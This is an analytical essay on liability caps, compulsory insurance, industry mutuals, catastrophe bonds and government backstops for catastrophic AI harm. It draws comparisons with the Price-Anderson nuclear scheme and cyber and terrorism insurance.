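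Claims from an American reactor accident have never exceeded the plant's own insurance coverage, so reactor owners have never had to pay for one another's accidents. AI proposals often borrow this part of the scheme, but no accident has tested it.

The 2011 Fukushima accident has caused more than $90 billion in damages to the public, according to media reports. A fund of $16.3 billion would cover about 18 per cent of that. But three reactors released radiation at Fukushima, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that in a similar accident American owners would pay a separate share for each reactor, raising the limit to $47.8 billion, or about half of the damage.

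Japan gave victims a right to full compensation by not capping the operator's liability, but it required only about $1.5 billion of insurance or other security for the site. The operator could not pay the rest of the compensation, so the government had to step in.

### The charge of subsidy

Critics call the American liability cap an unjustified subsidy because owners do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. The size of the subsidy depends mainly on how likely those accidents are. Suppose such an accident would cost $100 billion, about $84 billion more than the cap. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of one each year, its owner avoids an expected cost of about $840,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the owner avoids about $8.4 million a year.

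The subsidy is clearer for small reactors. A plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of insurance and would contribute nothing to other owners' accidents. Its liability would be capped at $560 million, and the federal government would pay for damage above the plant's insurance, up to that cap.

Supporters answer that the Act gives victims an assured source of money, perhaps sooner than an ordinary lawsuit would. This argument is strong because some companies hold each plant in a subsidiary with few other assets, and a serious accident could bankrupt that subsidiary at once. Victims would then be far better off with a right to $16.3 billion from the whole industry than with a right to unlimited damages from the subsidiary.

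But this justifies the compulsory insurance and the shared payments better than it justifies the cap. Congress could have kept the owner liable for any damage beyond the fund, or charged the owner a fee for protection from that liability. The industry still defends the cap with the original argument, that companies would not build reactors without it. Whether that is enough depends on how much the country wants reactors.

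### Why liability alone may not make a developer careful

A company that cannot pay the full damages a court could award is "judgment-proof". Its victims do not receive full compensation, and it has less reason to prevent the harm.

Suppose a developer's work has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A precaution that halves the risk and costs $20 million a year would be worthwhile, because it would reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year.

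If the developer has $50 billion to lose, its own expected loss is only $5 million a year. The precaution would save it $2.5 million a year, so it declines to spend the $20 million. A negligence rule barely helps, because even if the precaution freed the developer from all liability, it would save only the $5 million.

Compulsory insurance could change the developer's decision if the insurer charged according to risk. The precaution lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 1 in 20,000, so:

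yearly saving on the premium = insurance cover ÷ 20,000

Setting the saving equal to $20 million gives cover of $400 billion.

| Amount the payer could lose | Yearly saving from the precaution | Worth $20 million a year? |
|---|---|---|
| $16.3 billion (the Price-Anderson fund) | $0.8 million | No |
| $50 billion (the developer's assets) | $2.5 million | No |
| $200 billion | $10 million | No |
| $400 billion | $20 million | Just |
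| $1 trillion (the full harm) | $50 million | Yes |

Insurance on the nuclear scale would therefore help victims of a smaller accident but would hardly affect this developer's behaviour. Cheaper precautions are easier to encourage. A precaution that cost $500,000 and halved the risk would be worth buying even if the developer stood to lose only the Price-Anderson amount.

The problem is less severe for a company like Google, whose parent is worth trillions of dollars, than for developers with fewer assets. Anthropic told prospective investors that the losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Its insurance had not fully covered even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

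### Trout's proposal for AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts nuclear law to this problem. Cristian Trout wrote it as an independent researcher. He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price and cover AI risk, so he has a professional interest in a larger market for AI insurance.

His rules would apply only to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer's liability for them would be:

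- strict, although the developer could still object that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it;
- exclusive, so that victims could sue only the developer;
- limited, with a cap well above what the developer could pay by itself and compulsory insurance to provide the money.

Trout argues that a cap on liability takes little from victims, because bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. He also thinks insurance premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. He expects liability beyond about $200 billion to make developers do less business without making them more careful.

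The trillion-dollar example casts doubt on that last claim. With $200 billion at stake, the precaution saves $10 million and costs $20 million, so neither the developer nor its insurer has a financial reason to insist on it. A regulator would have to require it. The cap is also far above what private insurers could provide. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars would already strain them.

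Trout sees another advantage in compulsory insurance. The developer that most underestimates a danger is likely to move fastest and may well win the market. Premiums make even an overconfident company pay now for the risk of an uncertain future loss.

Exclusive liability suits AI less well than reactors. Nuclear treaties place liability on the operator, which controls the plant, and shield the company that designed it. A developer that hosts its own model is both designer and operator. But if a bank downloads an open-weight model and connects it to its payment system, the bank is the operator, and Trout's rule would still hold the developer liable. He argues that developers are usually best placed to prevent harm, especially from more autonomous models. This argument is less convincing when the bank chose what the model could control. The law could let the developer pay victims first and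 then recover money from a careless deployer.

Someone would also have to decide when the special rules applied. The NRC can rely partly on radiation measurements, but an AI agency might have to decide whether a model had contributed to an epidemic while the disease was still spreading. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

Liability insurance is also an expensive way to compensate people. Many victims already have health insurance, so a developer's policy may pay for the same injury a second time, and customers bear the cost through higher prices. Mark Geistfeld makes this argument against broad strict liability in a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog. The argument is stronger for excluding everyday injuries from a compulsory scheme than for excluding catastrophes, which could overwhelm ordinary insurers too.

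### A mutual owned by the developers

Ordinary insurers may refuse to cover AI catastrophes. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) therefore favours an industry mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by the developers it covers. Each developer would pay premiums based on its size and risk. The mutual would also inspect developers, set safety conditions and fund research.

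The nuclear industry has a liability pool and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers plant owners' own losses. The insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. After one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute raised them with the company's board and the NRC, and the utility's two most senior executives lost their jobs.

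Reactor owners accept such interference because one company's accident can turn the public against all of them. AI developers have a similar reason to watch one another, but each would also prefer its rivals to pay for the safety research.

But there are far fewer AI developers than reactors. If five developers shared a $15 billion bill, each would owe $3 billion, compared with about $158 million for each reactor. For $400 billion, each would owe $80 billion, and the company that caused the disaster might already be bankrupt. A mutual this small cannot spread risk well. Trout accepts that pooling works poorly for rare disasters and expects most of the benefit to come from monitoring. A member that would pay a fifth of the bill has good reason to ask what its rivals are doing, but they may not want to show it their unreleased models.

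Developers might also insure themselves through a "captive", a subsidiary that covers only its parent. A captive neither spreads the risk nor provides an independent check, so Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, would require developers to carry insurance for named catastrophes and would not count captives towards that requirement. If developers did not form a mutual, the government could make insurers set up a joint pool, which would probably charge more than a mutual.

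An insurer would at least have a better incentive than the private verifiers proposed in several AI bills, because it would lose money if it approved a dangerous model. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this argument for compulsory insurance.

### Can insurers judge rare dangers?

These proposals assume that insurers can estimate the chance of events that have hardly ever happened. Trout's main evidence is a 1981 study of nuclear premiums, which implied that insurers expected about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years. The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had estimated one in 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 analysis of actual incidents that found the insurers' figure more accurate.

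The comparison makes insurers look somewhat better than they should. The worldwide record is about one core melt in 4,000 reactor-years, so the insurers' estimate of the risk was ten times too high and the government's was five times too low. Reactors became safer after Three Mile Island, so the insurers may have been closer for the plants of the 1970s. But the study appeared two years after that accident, when the danger was already obvious. Insurers also charge more when they are unsure, so a high premium doesn't necessarily mean they expect many accidents.

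The insurers also risked only a fixed sum. Adjusted for inflation, the cover that American Nuclear Insurers offers is little more than insurers offered in 1957. The episode shows that insurers can be usefully cautious about a danger they recognise, but it is much weaker evidence that they could price a trillion-dollar AI disaster.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurance to disappoint in the same ways as cyber insurance. For years, companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, so insurers could not tell how often they happened or what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

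Cyber insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Many relied on long questionnaires that missed technical details, and an insurer that asked for more intrusive checks could lose business to a competitor. Insurers set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security earned little or no discount. After an attack, the lawyers insurers provided sometimes kept investigators' findings out of written reports in case a plaintiff obtained them. This protected the customer in court but made it harder to learn which defences worked.

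Trout replies that cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017, insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums, despite two of the most damaging attacks in history. He attributes the later surge in claims to the pandemic. Premiums based on size still discourage companies from expanding a risky activity too quickly. Insurers have also begun to scan customers' systems continuously and to require measures such as a second login step.

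Insurers' profits show that they protected themselves, partly by excluding or limiting the worst losses. Schwarcz and Wolff dispute that customers became safer, and profits don't show that they did. The newer scanning answers Schwarcz and Wolff better because it gives insurers information that questionnaires missed.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different markets. Cyber insurers compete for thousands of customers and cannot study each one closely. American Nuclear Insurers has few customers and no real competitor for liability cover, so it can send engineers to every plant. Insurance for the thousands of businesses that deploy AI will probably resemble cyber insurance, whereas a compulsory scheme for a few frontier developers would resemble nuclear insurance, although its insurers would have to assess a technology that changes much faster than reactors do. Both sides want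 companies to disclose more about incidents and safeguards, and insurers could not set sensible premiums without that information.

### What insurers covered in 2026

Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026, more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mentioned AI nor charged for it. Insurers call this silent cover. If a business's agent causes harm, its general liability policy may pay, or the business may have to argue in court that the policy covers the harm.

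Insurers have been excluding AI from their coverage. Since January 2026, they have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and others have filed their own exclusions, and American regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such forms. In July, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that more insurers were preparing to follow.

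Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the exclusions cover. Suppose an employee uses a chatbot to draft a safety manual, misses a mistake in it, and a worker is injured. The insurer could say the injury arose out of AI, and the employer could blame ordinary human carelessness.

A smaller group of insurers sells cover specifically for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found insurers offering cover for models that become less accurate over time, false statements by chatbots, copyright claims and deepfake fraud. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, which are often more generous than the contracts, so it does not predict what an insurer would pay.

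The largest of these specialised policies pay up to $50 million. That would give each of the 300 virus victims' families about $167,000. They would have to get the rest from the developer, if it had the money and a court found it liable.

Insurers worry most that many customers will claim at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments, so one faulty update could cause losses at thousands of firms on the same day. An insurer can cover many houses with limited capital because house fires in different cities rarely happen together. It needs much more capital to cover losses that all come from a single model. Leung and colleagues consider this risk of simultaneous losses the clearest new problem that AI poses for insurers.

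In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants the government to help build an AI insurance market, because businesses may hesitate to use systems they cannot insure. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers and brokers, think businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if the industry shares data and agrees on standards. That much cover would pay for serious accidents, but not for a pandemic.

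### Catastrophe bonds and government backstops

Insurers already pass some hurricane and earthquake risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a trust and earn a high rate of interest. If the specified disaster happens, the trust pays out and the investors lose some or all of their money. With similar bonds for AI, the money would be set aside from the start, so paying victims would not depend on the developer staying in business.

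Setting aside all the money in advance is expensive. If a $1 billion catastrophe bond has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing its full value, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. But investors who could not check the risk might demand an extra 2 per cent interest, or $20 million a year. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber insurance cover, and the entire world market for them was worth much less than $100 billion in 2025.

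An AI bond would also need a clear trigger. An earthquake bond can pay out when a tremor reaches a set magnitude, but no instrument can show that a model caused an epidemic. Some researchers hope that bond prices would reveal how dangerous investors think AI is. Trout and colleagues doubt it, because investors know much less than developers and would still need audits and tests.

Losses that insurers, developers and investors do not cover fall on victims or taxpayers, and a government backstop sets in advance how much taxpayers will pay. The Price-Anderson Act began as a backstop in 1957, when private insurers offered $60 million of cover and the government added $500 million. After 1975, payments from reactor owners gradually replaced the government's share for large reactors. An AI scheme could start in the same way, with government cover that shrank as the industry's own fund grew.

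The terrorism insurance market shows the danger of waiting. After paying $32.5 billion for the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew from terrorism cover or raised their prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Some building projects stopped because lenders required insurance that nobody would sell. Congress then agreed to share insurers' losses from future attacks. Trout and colleagues call that programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking.

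A government can reduce this danger by charging for its protection. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes fees based on risk, which would help fund AI safety research. He prefers them to Weil's punitive damages because they would cause less litigation and developers would know in advance which risks to reduce.

Such a fee could close the gap in the trillion-dollar example. Suppose private insurance covers the first $200 billion and the government covers the other $800 billion. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the fair fee is $80 million. Halving the risk would save the developer $40 million on the fee and $10 million on its insurance premium. The total of $50 million equals the precaution's full value to society, so the developer would be willing to spend $20 million on it.

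The risk is hard to agree on. If officials put the yearly chance of a disaster at 5 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent, the fee would be $40 billion. Any scheme that covers rare disasters looks profitable until one happens, so the modest profit that Price-Anderson has earned the government is no guide to the risk.

Until estimates improve, a government could rely more on conditions than on price and offer a backstop only to developers that meet security and disclosure rules. The Energy Department has a similar arrangement with the contractors that run its nuclear sites. It covers their liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident, and can fine them for breaking safety rules. Their managers can also face criminal charges for deliberate violations.
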